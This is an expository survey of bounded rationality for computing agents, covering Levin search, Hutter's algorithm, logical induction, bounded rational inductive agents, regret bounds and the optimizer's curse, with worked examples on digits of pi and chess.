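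Russell and Subramanian use the construction to build what they call a universal program. It runs the best program for a short known deadline, then the best program for a deadline twice as long, and so on. If the machine is four times faster than the original, then whenever the universal program is interrupted, it has already finished a program designed for a deadline at least as long as the time elapsed. If the component programs are only asymptotically optimal, the machine must be faster still.

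With the two mail-sorting networks and deadlines of one, two, four and eight seconds, the universal program runs the fast network three times before it runs the slow one. On the original machine, it gets the slow network's answer after eight seconds, and its expected score is 0.44, compared with 0.52 for the best sequence. That score beats running either network alone, although the program uses no information about when letters arrive. On a machine four times faster, its score would be about 0.71.

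Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an earlier result by Angelopoulos and Shahin Kamali, in which a correct prediction of the interruption time lowers the factor from 4 to 2, while a wrong one leaves it no higher than 4. If the agent expects an interruption after 100 seconds, it can scale its limits so that a 50-second run ends at that moment. But if the interruption comes a tenth of a second early, the longest finished run is only 25 seconds, and the factor is back to almost 4. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that every schedule with both guarantees is this sensitive to small errors. If the agent has a probability distribution over interruption times, their method guarantees an average factor of about 2.77 when the distribution is right.

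The universal program can't always tell when to stop. If no deadline arrives but each second of delay makes the result less valuable, the right stopping time depends on how quickly the value falls. Russell and Subramanian therefore give the program a target quality, which they call an aspiration level, using Simon's term. Someone who knows how quickly the value falls has to set this target.

### Sharing time among all programs

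The universal program needs a good component for each deadline. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search method that works without such components on problems whose solutions are easy to check. For example, finding the factors of a 200-digit number is hard, but checking proposed factors only requires multiplying them.

*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, introduces the method with two algorithms. An agent that doesn't know which is faster can run both at half speed and stop when either finds a solution. This takes at most twice as long as the faster one would take alone.

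Levin search does this with every possible program. It can't give infinitely many programs equal shares, so a program *p* that is *l(p)* bits long gets a fraction $2^{-l(p)}$ of the time. If the programs are written in a code where none is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most 1. The search checks each output and stops at the first correct one. If *p* would solve the problem *x*, the search takes at most

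$$2^{l(p)} \cdot \text{time}_p^{+}(x)$$

where $\text{time}_p^{+}(x)$ is the time that *p* needs to find the solution, plus the time to check it.

Levin search doesn't need to estimate the value of any computation, yet for each program that solves the problem, it takes at most a fixed multiple of that program's running time. The multiple doesn't depend on the input.

The multiple is usually far too large. For a program of 100 bits, or about 13 typed characters, it is roughly 10<sup>30</sup>. If that program runs in a millionth of a second, Levin search is guaranteed to finish within 40 quadrillion years. The designer can reduce the multiple by choosing a programming language in which useful programs are short, but must guess which programs will be useful.

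Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reports that researchers have successfully applied Levin search to some difficult machine-learning problems. He adds that the method doesn't suit many problems because checking an answer takes too long. For example, checking the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) may take as long as computing it again.

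### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter avoids checking answers by looking for proofs about programs. His algorithm starts with a program *p\** that solves the problem correctly but perhaps slowly, or with a formal specification of the solution. It then divides its time among three processes:

- One process uses 10% of the time to go through all possible proofs in a formal system. It looks for proofs that some program *p* always gives the same output as *p\** and never takes longer than a stated bound $t_p$. It adds each such program to a list.
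- Another 10% goes to calculating the bounds of the listed programs for the current input *x*, to find the program with the lowest one.
- The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the lowest bound found so far, for one step, then two, four, eight and so on. At each restart, the process switches to a better program if there is one.

For every program *p* that has such a proof, the total time is at most

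$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the bound. The 5 comes from the same doubling as in the unknown-deadline construction. Repeated restarts take up to four times as many steps as the bound allows for one run, and the process that makes them has 80% of the time, so the factor is 4/0.8 = 5.

The standard method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*<sup>3</sup> steps. If there is a method whose running time is provably proportional to *n*<sup>2</sup> log *n*, Hutter's algorithm would take about five times as long as that method on large enough matrices, even if nobody ever discovered the method or its proof.

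The practical difficulty is in the two constants:

$$d_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\,l(p)+l(t_p)} \qquad c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\,l(\text{proof})+1} \cdot O\!\left(l(\text{proof})^2\right)$$

The constant $c_p$ covers the search through all proofs up to the length of the one required. If that proof is only 1,000 bits long, about the length of a short sentence, and the unspecified factor in the *O* term is 1, then $c_p$ is about 10<sup>309</sup> steps. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 10<sup>36</sup>.

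Since $c_p$ doesn't depend on the input, it becomes negligible for large enough inputs. But if the fast program takes *n*<sup>2</sup> steps on *n* items, $c_p$ is the larger term until *n* reaches about 10<sup>154</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. On any real input, an algorithm that started with a working program would probably just run that program, and restarts would make it take up to five times as long. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and suggests that better theorem provers could reduce them.

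Hutter's algorithm is limited to programs with proofs of correctness and speed. This restriction is essential because Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, since every program for them has a faster alternative. The algorithm also needs a precise specification of the problem, and Hutter says it doesn't help at all with poorly specified ones.

### Who finds the program?

The main objection to bounded optimality is that someone still has to find the program. For chess on an eight-megabyte machine, the definition identifies the best of 2<sup>67,108,864</sup> programs but gives no practical way to find it. Levin search and Hutter's algorithm do search for the program, but they take far too long. So a designer, evolution or a learning process has to make the choice that the agent no longer makes.

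A designer also has limited time, so the regress starts again with the designer. Even for the mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian had to supply the networks, their accuracies and the distribution of arrival times. If letters actually arrived every 5.5 seconds, the sequence that scores 0.52 in the two-network example would score 0.40, and the slow network alone would score 0.80. The calculation can also take too long. John Binder showed that any method that can get information about arrival times only by looking up individual probabilities needs exponentially many lookups in the worst case.

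Evolution can improve programs without an agent choosing among them, but it doesn't guarantee the best program. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) says that much of human behaviour results from evolutionary accident, and he doesn't assume that nature has configured the brain in the best possible way.

Russell and Subramanian prove a stronger result for learning. Suppose that, for each running time, a learning algorithm produces a network whose accuracy is within 0.02 of the best possible, and estimates that accuracy to within 0.01. The sequence built from these estimates scores at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 less than the bounded-optimal sequence. The learning algorithm meets these conditions only with high probability, and its training examples must come from the environment where the sorter will work.

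Someone still has to choose the learning algorithm, and *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) examines tools that do this automatically. Such a tool usually has to train and test a candidate method to find out how good it is, so it must decide which candidates to try before its time runs out. This is another metalevel problem, and Hüllermeier and colleagues doubt that existing tools solve it in a provably optimal way.

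Defenders of bounded optimality can reply that it defines a target, not a method for reaching it. Russell describes the best program for a machine as the one "that we should aim for". A target can be useful even if nobody knows how to reach it. For example, a designer can find out which of two mail-sorting programs is better by running both on a sample of letters, without knowing the best program. Perfect rationality also defines a target, but no real machine can reach it.

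This answers the objection that the standard is empty. But the standard doesn't determine how long a designer should search for a program, because it counts the program's running time but not the time spent finding it. A designer who could have a good program today or the best one in ten years might sensibly take the good one.

The target also depends on which cases the designer includes. If the only case is the $2 ticket on the trillionth digit of pi, the bounded-optimal program computes nothing. It always buys the ticket if the digit is in fact a 7, and always refuses it otherwise, because the definition selects whichever fixed response is best. The designer would have to know the digit to know which program this is.

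The result makes more sense if the program must handle millions of tickets on different digits and has no room to store the answers. If a tenth of those digits are 7s, computing each digit first is worth 80 cents a ticket, as in the original example, but the one-tenth probability is now a frequency across tickets. A buyer with a single ticket can use that frequency only if she has a reason to treat her digit like the others.

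## Learning from results which computations to trust

Someone who bets on digits of pi for years sees how often each way of guessing wins, which can give her a reason to treat a new digit like the earlier ones. Three theories build on this idea. In each, an agent faces a long series of questions or choices, and a program has more influence on the agent if following it has worked well so far. The agent doesn't have to know in advance which programs are good.

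### Probabilities as prices

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, ask what probabilities a reasoner should give to mathematical claims before it has time to prove or refute them. Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, and the reasoner revises its probabilities. The theory treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives 10% to the claim that a certain digit of pi is a 7 must buy and sell shares in that claim at 10 cents.

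A trader is a program that reads the prices so far and decides what to buy and sell. It can make money without understanding the claims. For example, a trader can compare the price of a claim with the price of its double negation, which is logically equivalent. It buys the cheaper and sells the more expensive one, so it gains whenever the two prices differ.

A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses do not. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the prover takes ten days to prove it. A trader that buys one share a day risks at most $5 before the proof appears, and after that every new share earns it 50 cents for certain. The possible winnings and losses include the value of shares in claims that are still open, under every assignment of true and false that the proved statements have not yet ruled out.

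A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

This criterion relaxes the requirement in an old argument for the laws of probability, which says that a rational person never accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, note that a bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that the person doesn't can construct such a set, so only a logically omniscient person would be safe. A logical inductor has to withstand only bookmakers with limited computing power, and it may lose a finite amount to each of them.

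### An algorithm that combines the traders

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion. Their algorithm works through a list of all efficient traders and simulates the first *n* of them on day *n*. It has three parts:

- Budgeter makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget.
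- TradingFirm merges all the copies into one large trader. It multiplies the orders of trader number *k* with budget *b* by 2<sup>−*k*−*b*</sup>. If every copy lost its whole budget, the firm would lose only $2.
- MarketMaker sets the day's prices in response to the firm's orders. It chooses them so that the trades on day *n* can earn the firm at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars, whichever claims turn out to be true. Over all days, the firm can therefore never gain more than $1.

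If an efficient trader could exploit these prices, one of its copies inside the firm would win without limit. The other copies could lose at most $2 in total, so the firm would also win without limit. Since the firm can't gain more than $1, no efficient trader can exploit these prices.

In a simplified case, two traders bet on a new digit of pi each day. Let *p* be the price of a share in the claim that the day's digit is a 7. After weighting, one trader buys 5(0.1 − *p*) shares and the other buys 2.5(0.5 − *p*), where a negative number means selling. Their orders cancel out at a price of about 23 cents. If one digit in ten is a 7, the second trader pays about 23 cents for shares worth 10 cents on average, and loses about 9 cents a day to the first. Once the second trader has lost its budget, the first sets the price alone, at 10 cents.

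MarketMaker can always find suitable prices because the definition of a trader requires its orders to change continuously with the prices. Consider the claim "the price of this claim today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other would make money whatever the price was. But a trader whose orders change continuously from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. Logical inductors learn to price such claims so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether the price is below 50 cents.

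### What an unexploitable reasoner learns

The price of every claim eventually settles, because if it kept swinging, a trader could profit forever by buying low and selling high. The settled prices obey the laws of probability, and the price of every provable claim settles at $1.

A logical inductor learns to predict provable claims sooner than a program that waits for their proofs. Suppose a fast program generates one true claim a day, and each claim takes far longer to prove than the one before. From some day on, a logical inductor gives each new claim a probability close to 1 on the day it appears, however long its proof will take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

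Another theorem gives the probability of one tenth needed for the $2 ticket on a digit of pi. If a tenth of the claims in a sequence are true and no efficient method can predict which, the inductor's probabilities for them approach one tenth. This applies only to digits that the traders can't calculate. An efficient trader has enough time on day *n* to compute the *n*th digit of pi, so the inductor has to meet the very high standard of learning the actual digits. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its fourth value is already far too large to write out. They have to assume that there is no shortcut to computing these digits.

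*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one answer to how to assign probabilities to unproved statements. Logical induction gives a bounded reasoner the kind of probabilities that the value of computation (VOC) requires as inputs, but it doesn't choose computations. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their algorithm wastes resources and does not "think about what to think about". For example, there is no obvious way to direct it to work on Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem about prime numbers. They suggest that a different program could do the directing and use a partly trained inductor to identify which other facts are likely to be relevant, but they call this idea purely speculative.

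### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

An agent could put a logical inductor's probabilities into the expected utility formula and act on the result, but its beliefs about options it never takes can stay wrong. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and starts out believing that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing. It takes the $5 every time, so it never sees what happens when it takes the $10, and no trader in the logical inductor can profit by correcting the belief.

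In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) reject this use of logical inductors because of such problems with untaken options. Their agent learns only from the rewards it receives. In each round it picks one option from a set and estimates that option's reward, which lies between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that, in each round, recommends an option and promises a reward. The hypotheses might be all programs that run within some time limit, or all programs that fit into eight megabytes.

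A bounded rational inductive agent, or BRIA, has to meet two conditions:

- It does not overestimate. In the long run, the average of its estimates is no higher than the average of its rewards.
- It has evidence against the hypotheses it rejects. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it infinitely often by taking the option it recommends. In the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis, its record on those tests must fall below every limit as time goes on.

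The record of a hypothesis is the sum

$$\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{tests}} \left(\text{reward}_t - \text{promise}_t\right)$$

Either condition is easy to meet on its own. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and if an agent always estimates 1, no hypothesis can promise more. To meet both, the agent has to find the hypotheses that correctly promise high rewards.

### An auction over digits of pi

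Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by running an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis starts with zero wealth. It bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and adopts the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. In round *n*, hypothesis number *i* also receives an allowance of 1/(*n* × *i*<sup>2</sup>), whether or not it won.

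Suppose that in each round the agent can take 0.6 for certain or bet on a binary digit of pi. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Of the two hypotheses, Bold is first on the list. It recommends the bet and promises 0.9. Cautious recommends the certain option and promises 0.6. The first nine binary digits of pi after the point are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, but the agent cannot calculate them.

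| Round | Bold's bid | Cautious's bid | Winner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Bold (tie) | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.25 | Bold | 0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.38 | Bold | 1 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.46 | Bold | 0 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.52 | Bold | 0 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.57 | Cautious | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.60 | Cautious | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.60 | Cautious | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.60 | Bold | 0 |

After round 1, Bold receives its first allowance of 1, so it can bid its full promise of 0.9 in round 2. It pays the 0.9, wins nothing on the digit and receives an allowance of 0.5, which leaves it with 0.6. By round 6, it can bid only 0.2, and Cautious takes over. Cautious never loses money, because it always delivers what it promises. Bold saves its allowance, outbids Cautious again in round 9, and loses. It then has to save until round 16 for another test.

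The allowance gives a hypothesis further chances after a run of bad luck. It also limits how far the agent can overestimate, because a hypothesis can lose only what it has received. Over these nine rounds, the agent's estimates exceed its rewards by a total of 2.69, which is less than the 3.54 the two hypotheses have received in allowances. Even with infinitely many hypotheses, the allowances for the first million rounds add up to about 24, so the agent overestimates by at most about 0.000024 per round on average.

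### What the agent can count on

According to Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent of this kind needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. The same amount would not be enough, because one of the hypotheses would then be a program that worked out what the agent was about to do, recommended something else and promised a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, and so would break the second condition.

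If the agent can always identify an option that guarantees a certain reward, it earns at least that much on average in the long run. This protects it from schemes that repeatedly drain its money. If the agent can't predict an option's payoffs but can compute their average, it earns at least that average in the long run. For binary digits of pi, the agent needs no initial belief about the digits to learn to bet when the safe option pays less than 0.5 and take the safe option when it pays more.

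The theory also covers problems in which the rewards depend on the agent's own choice. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5, while option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this same problem and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always picked the better option would contradict itself, because knowing that it would choose A would make B better, and knowing that it would choose B would make A better. A BRIA observes that it gets nothing whenever it chooses B, and learns to choose A.

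For games between two such agents, Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, a result describing which patterns of play can last. The agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed move. One example is cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma where both players get 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each agent estimates its payoff at 0.6 and nearly always cooperates, but it still has to test the hypothesis that defecting yields 1. In the proof's construction, the players coordinate their random choices so that one tests such hypotheses only when the other defects. Each test therefore yields 0.3, which is 0.7 less than predicted. The hypothesis's record drops by that amount, and both agents can keep cooperating.

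Oesterheld and colleagues find this result compelling because each agent aims only for its reward in the current round, and standard learning rules lead to mutual defection in this game. But the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Two agents that nearly always defect can meet the criterion too. Cooperation also depends on the timing of the tests, because if one agent tested defection while the other was cooperating, the hypothesis would earn the predicted reward of 1.

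### A fixed core with a computer attached

In both theories so far, the agent works through a list of programs in an order fixed in advance. Turing reinforcement learning, proposed by Vanessa Kosoy, instead makes running a program one of the agent's actions. The agent has a small core that learns from rewards what to do, and a computer on which the core can run programs. The core treats this computer as part of its environment, but starts out knowing more about it than about the rest. It learns which programs to run, and when the results justify the resources, just as it learns to use any other tool.

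For example, suppose a lock opens each day for a different digit, and the agent has one second to enter it. The digit for day *n* is the last digit of the *n*th Fibonacci number, where each number is the sum of the two before it. The agent could recognise this rule after a dozen days. The shortest program for the rule calls itself, and on day 60 it makes about five trillion calls. At a billion calls a second, this takes 83 minutes, so an agent that relies on this program can't enter the digit in time, even though it knows the rule.

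A longer program is much faster. It looks up the digit in a table, which needs only 60 entries because the last digits repeat every 60 days. Learning the table from the lock alone would take at least 60 days, but between attempts the agent can use its computer to compare the table with the short program and learn that they agree. It then has a fast method that it has hardly tested on the lock. Kosoy hopes for a general theorem that an agent would learn to exploit any combination of a mathematical fact and a fact about its environment, given enough computation to learn the first and enough observation to learn the second.

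She justifies the core with a regret bound. An agent's regret is how much less total reward it earns than the best policy in some comparison class would have earned. A regret bound is a proven limit on regret that holds whenever one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Suppose each round is worth at most 1 and the regret after *T* rounds is at most 20√*T*. After 100 rounds the bound is 200, which is useless because the agent can't lose more than 100. After 10,000 rounds the bound averages 0.2 per round, and after a million it averages 0.02.

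The hypotheses can be incomplete models, each of which describes one pattern and leaves the rest of the environment unspecified. A small core can contain the rule for a lock even though it can't contain a full model of a world larger than itself. The bound then concerns the reward the agent could guarantee by using that pattern, however badly everything else turned out.

A regret bound depends heavily on its comparison class, the policies the agent is compared with. No practical agent could do nearly as well as a policy that already knew the output of every program, but success would mean too little if the comparison left out what the agent can learn by running programs. Kosoy compares the agent with policies that have to use the same computer and so face the same delays.

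Oesterheld and colleagues object to regret as a standard of rationality because an agent can sometimes reduce it by earning less. Their example has two options whose payoffs depend on the probability *p* that the agent takes the first. The first option pays 1/4 + *p*/2, and the second always pays *p*/4 more than the first. An agent that always takes the first option gets 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because the second would have paid 1. An agent that always takes the second gets only 0.25 and has no regret. This is a good objection if regret compares single options while holding the agent's probabilities fixed. Kosoy instead compares whole policies, and her hypotheses can specify how the environment responds to each policy. Always taking the first option is then the better policy, because it earns 0.75 rather than 0.25.

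The core is also the part that nothing inside the agent has checked, so it lies on the boundary described earlier. A regret bound supports the core with a proof instead of another layer of deliberation. The proof covers only environments that fit one of the agent's hypotheses, so the designer still has to justify the choice of hypotheses.

### How long a record takes to build

Logical induction permits any finite amount of error. If someone replaced an inductor's prices for the first billion days with random numbers, it would still be a logical inductor. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues does somewhat better, because the limits on TradingFirm also limit what each trader can win. The firm gains at most $1 and its other copies of traders lose at most $2 in total, so trader number *k* with budget *b* can win at most 3 × 2<sup>*k*+*b*</sup> dollars. For the twentieth trader with a budget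 of $1, this is about $6.3 million. If that trader earns 10 cents from each mispriced claim, the algorithm could make about 63 million such mistakes. For the hundredth trader, the limit is about 10<sup>31</sup> dollars.

The real losses may be far smaller, but nobody can calculate in general when the prices become reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues refer to the algorithm's "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

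The auction can be just as slow. Suppose the hundredth hypothesis could predict every digit of pi. To get its first test, it has to outbid Cautious, which requires a wealth of more than 0.6. Its allowance in round *n* is 1/(10,000*n*), so accumulating that much takes more than 10<sup>2600</sup> rounds. An allowance of 1/(√*n* × *i*<sup>2</sup>) for the *i*th hypothesis also meets the conditions of the proof and shortens the wait to about nine million rounds, but it permits more overestimation along the way. The BRIA criterion concerns only the limit, so it gives no reason to prefer either schedule.

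Regret bounds are better in this respect, because they give a figure for every finite time. The figure usually grows with the complexity of the true hypothesis, though, so an agent in a complicated environment may have to wait a long time before the bound excludes anything. Oesterheld and colleagues respond to such complaints by arguing that no theory can specify the best use of, say, ten hours on a particular computer for every problem. They also point out that designing a bounded-optimal program is generally hard, whereas they can write down a general BRIA, though it behaves reasonably only in the limit.

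### What a test can cost

A logical inductor tests its traders in simulation and learns from whatever the theorem prover proves, so a bad trader wastes computing time but does no harm in the world. A BRIA has to test its hypotheses by taking real actions, but in the auction over digits of pi it loses little reward by doing so. Once Cautious can bid 0.6, Bold loses at least 0.1 on average in each further test, if the digits behave like coin flips. Bold's allowances add up to about 14 over a million rounds, so the agent should expect fewer than 200 tests. Each test gives up 0.1 of reward on average, so the expected total loss is less than 20, compared with the 600,000 the certain option would have yielded.

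Tests are far more dangerous if a mistake can be permanent. Suppose a hypothesis recommends pressing a button and promises a reward of 1, but pressing it destroys the agent's equipment and makes every later reward zero. If the hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent has to test it by pressing the button. Once its estimates have fallen to zero, the agent still meets both conditions, because no hypothesis can achieve a higher reward. The theory leaves out this loss because it evaluates each choice only by the reward in the current round.

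Regret bounds have the same problem. Suppose a familiar lever pays 0.5 a day for 1,000 days. A new lever either pays 1 every day or permanently breaks the machine the first time anyone pulls it. An agent that never pulls the new lever has a regret of 500 if the lever pays, and an agent that pulls it on the first day has a regret of 500 if it breaks the machine. Tossing a coin on the first day and sticking to the result gives an expected regret of 250 in either case, which is a quarter of the number of days. That share stays the same however long the machine runs. Learning doesn't help, because the agent can only find out what the new lever does by pulling it, which may break the machine.

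Kosoy has sketched a way to deal with such traps. Her agent starts with prior beliefs about which environments are likely, including some with traps. Working out the best policy for these beliefs is usually intractable, but the agent can calculate what the beliefs predict after any history of observations. It treats these predictions as programs to run on its computer and looks for simpler hypotheses about them. A useful hypothesis might consist of a few rules that mark certain actions as safe and guarantee that safe actions cause no lasting loss. The agent can search for such rules in simulation, where mistakes do no harm, and then follow them while exploring the real environment. It repeats the search as observations come in, so that it can use a helpful rule whenever its current beliefs support one.

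This would let the agent do the most dangerous part of exploration in simulation. The idea is only a sketch, however. The simulated lever can break the simulated machine only if the agent's prior beliefs include that possibility, so an agent that starts out certain that levers are harmless will mark the new lever as safe.

### Choices without a record

The three theories are least useful to someone buying a single ticket. A logical inductor can assign any price to one claim on one day, and a regret bound for one round typically rules nothing out. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't give the odds at which to bet on Goldbach's conjecture. Their agent must eventually learn to treat remote binary digits of pi as even bets, but it may treat the first thousand in any way.

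One reply is that few choices are entirely new. A BRIA's decision problems can mix bets on digits with chess moves and medical decisions, and a hypothesis keeps its wealth from one problem to the next. A hypothesis that treats all remote digits alike can earn wealth on earlier digits and then bid on a digit that the agent has never considered. A person would defend the probability of one tenth in roughly the same way.

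But a hypothesis can also use wealth earned on one kind of problem to back bad advice on another. Suppose a hypothesis makes modest promises about chess moves, does better than it promised, and builds up a wealth of 1. It can then promise 0.9 for a treatment in the agent's first medical decision and win the auction with no track record in medicine. If the treatment fails, the hypothesis loses its bid and the agent trusts it less next time. The error is still compatible with the criterion because one bad round barely changes a long average, even if the patient was the only one the agent would ever treat.

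To prevent this, a designer could keep a separate record for each kind of problem. Each record would then grow more slowly, and someone would have to decide which problems belong together. If the kinds are narrow enough, every choice is the first of its kind, and the agent's action depends on its starting point: the order of the traders, the allowances of the hypotheses, or the core's prior beliefs.

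## What the output of a computation licenses

At the end of her minute, the chess player has examined ten lines out of a hundred, and a knight move looks best, with an advantage she estimates at 0.8 pawns. Before she decides what to believe about the move, she has to consider that this estimate is the highest of several rough ones and that a longer analysis would probably change it. An agent that reasons by formal proof has the further difficulty that it may prove something about its own action and then make the conclusion true by acting on it.

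### Probabilities that change through thought alone

I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that can change through calculation, without any new observation. A chess player might give 60% to the claim that White can force a win, then raise it to 75% after thinking for a minute, although no piece has moved.

The laws of probability don't allow an agent to change its probabilities through computation alone, because they require it to be certain already of everything that follows from what it knows. Hacking and others proposed that an agent should have to respect an implication only once it has proved it. This lets probabilities change as the agent computes, but it doesn't determine what they should be. Before proving a claim, the agent may give it a probability of 10%, 50% or 99%.

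Researchers also disagree about whether it makes sense to treat a deterministic calculation as a random event. MacFie (2017) stresses in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* that nothing is random about whether a proof exists. He quotes the logician Gottlob Frege, who thought that mathematics lacks the uniformity that makes induction reliable elsewhere. Every number has properties of its own, unlike balls in an urn, which are interchangeable for sampling.

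A conjecture by George Pólya shows the danger of extrapolating from checked cases. It states that, up to any number from 2 onwards, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors. Someone who checked the first 900 million cases and treated them as random draws with an unknown success rate would have put the chance of the pattern holding for another ten million at about 99%, but it fails at 906,150,257.

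Kurt Gödel was more optimistic. He considered the claim that, for every *n*, at least one digit of pi between the *n*th and the *n*²th is not zero, and held that its probability approaches 1 as one checks more values of *n*. George Boolos asked how anyone would calculate such a probability, and at which *n* it would pass 0.999. If the digits behave like independent random draws, it passes 0.999 after one digit is checked. For *n* = 2, only the third digit lies in between, and it isn't zero. For *n* = 3, there are five digits, which would all be zero one time in 100,000, and every later case is far less likely to fail. But this answer depends entirely on the assumption of random draws, which Frege and Boolos would question.

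MacFie replies that we can judge a method for assigning probabilities only over a whole class of questions. For a single question the best output is simply the truth, 1 or 0. Over a class, we can give the method a penalty for each question, such as the squared difference between its stated probability and the truth. Suppose a tenth of the digits in some class are 7s, and a method gives every digit the same probability *q* of being a 7. Its average penalty is

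$$0.1(1-q)^2 + 0.9q^2$$

The average penalty is lowest at *q* = 0.1, where it equals 0.09. A method that always answers 0 gets 0.10, and one that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. Computing every digit would reduce the penalty to zero, but MacFie compares only methods that run within a fixed resource limit. On this account, the randomness comes from which question the agent faces, so the digits themselves can be fixed, as Frege insists.

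This gives dynamic probabilities a clear meaning, but someone has to choose the class. MacFie accepts that placing a single question in a class is partly subjective. He also assumes that whoever compares the methods can do any analysis required, because doubts about that would start a regress.

If a computation is unfinished, the class should take into account where it stopped. Suppose a chess program always looks four moves ahead, and the fourth move is a queen capturing a defended pawn. The program counts the pawn as won because it has not reached the recapture that loses the queen. Its estimates might be right on average over all positions but far too high when it stops halfway through an exchange. A player who knows this should discount the estimate or let the program finish the exchange.

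### The estimate that won

Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate and takes that estimate at face value should expect to be disappointed.

Suppose three options are all worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal chance. There are eight equally likely combinations of errors. In seven of them at least one option has an estimate of +1, and in the eighth they all have −1. The highest estimate therefore averages

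$$\frac{7 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1)}{8} = 0.75$$

The option the agent picks is still worth 0. Each estimate is unbiased, but the agent is more likely to pick an option whose error is positive. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes. In this example it is 0.5 with two options and about 0.998 with ten.

Smith and Winkler use normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85. It is smaller if the options differ in value, because the best option's higher value then often leads the agent to pick it. Their paper overstated this effect because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*.

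| Gap in value between neighbouring options | Chance of picking the best | Expected disappointment, first version | Expected disappointment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

An agent can usually choose well and still badly overestimate how good its choice is. With a gap of 1, the agent picks the best option almost three times in four, but on average it gets about half a unit less than it estimated.

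That error leads to bad choices when the agent compares the winner with an option whose value it knows well. If the agent can also choose a safe option worth 0.5, then seven times in eight it sees an estimate of +1 for at least one of the three worthless options, turns down the safe one and gets nothing. It averages about 0.06, when it could have had 0.5 every time.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction. Before looking at any estimate, the agent forms a view of what options of this kind are usually worth. If their true values have mean *m* and variance τ², and the estimate $x_i$ has an error with variance $\sigma_i^2$, both normally distributed, the agent should replace the estimate with

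$$\hat{\mu}_i = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_i^2}\,(x_i - m)$$

This correction pulls each estimate towards the mean, and pulls less reliable estimates harder. The agent then picks the option with the highest corrected value. If the model is right, the agent should expect no disappointment, because the corrected value is the average true value of options with the same estimate and reliability. An agent that knew the three options were all worth 0 would have τ² = 0 and would correct every estimate to 0.

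The correction keeps the estimates in the same order when they are all equally reliable, but otherwise it can change which option comes first. Suppose the chess player's moves have true values with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A quick look at a sacrifice gives an estimate of 2, with an error variance of 3. A careful study of a quiet move gives 1.2, with an error variance of 0.5. The corrected values are 0.5 for the sacrifice and 0.8 for the quiet move, so she should play the quiet move. A comment on *The optimizer's curse and wrong way reductions* points to a 2012 paper by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu on this effect. If reliability varies enough between options, an agent that trusts its raw estimates will predictably choose the wrong one.

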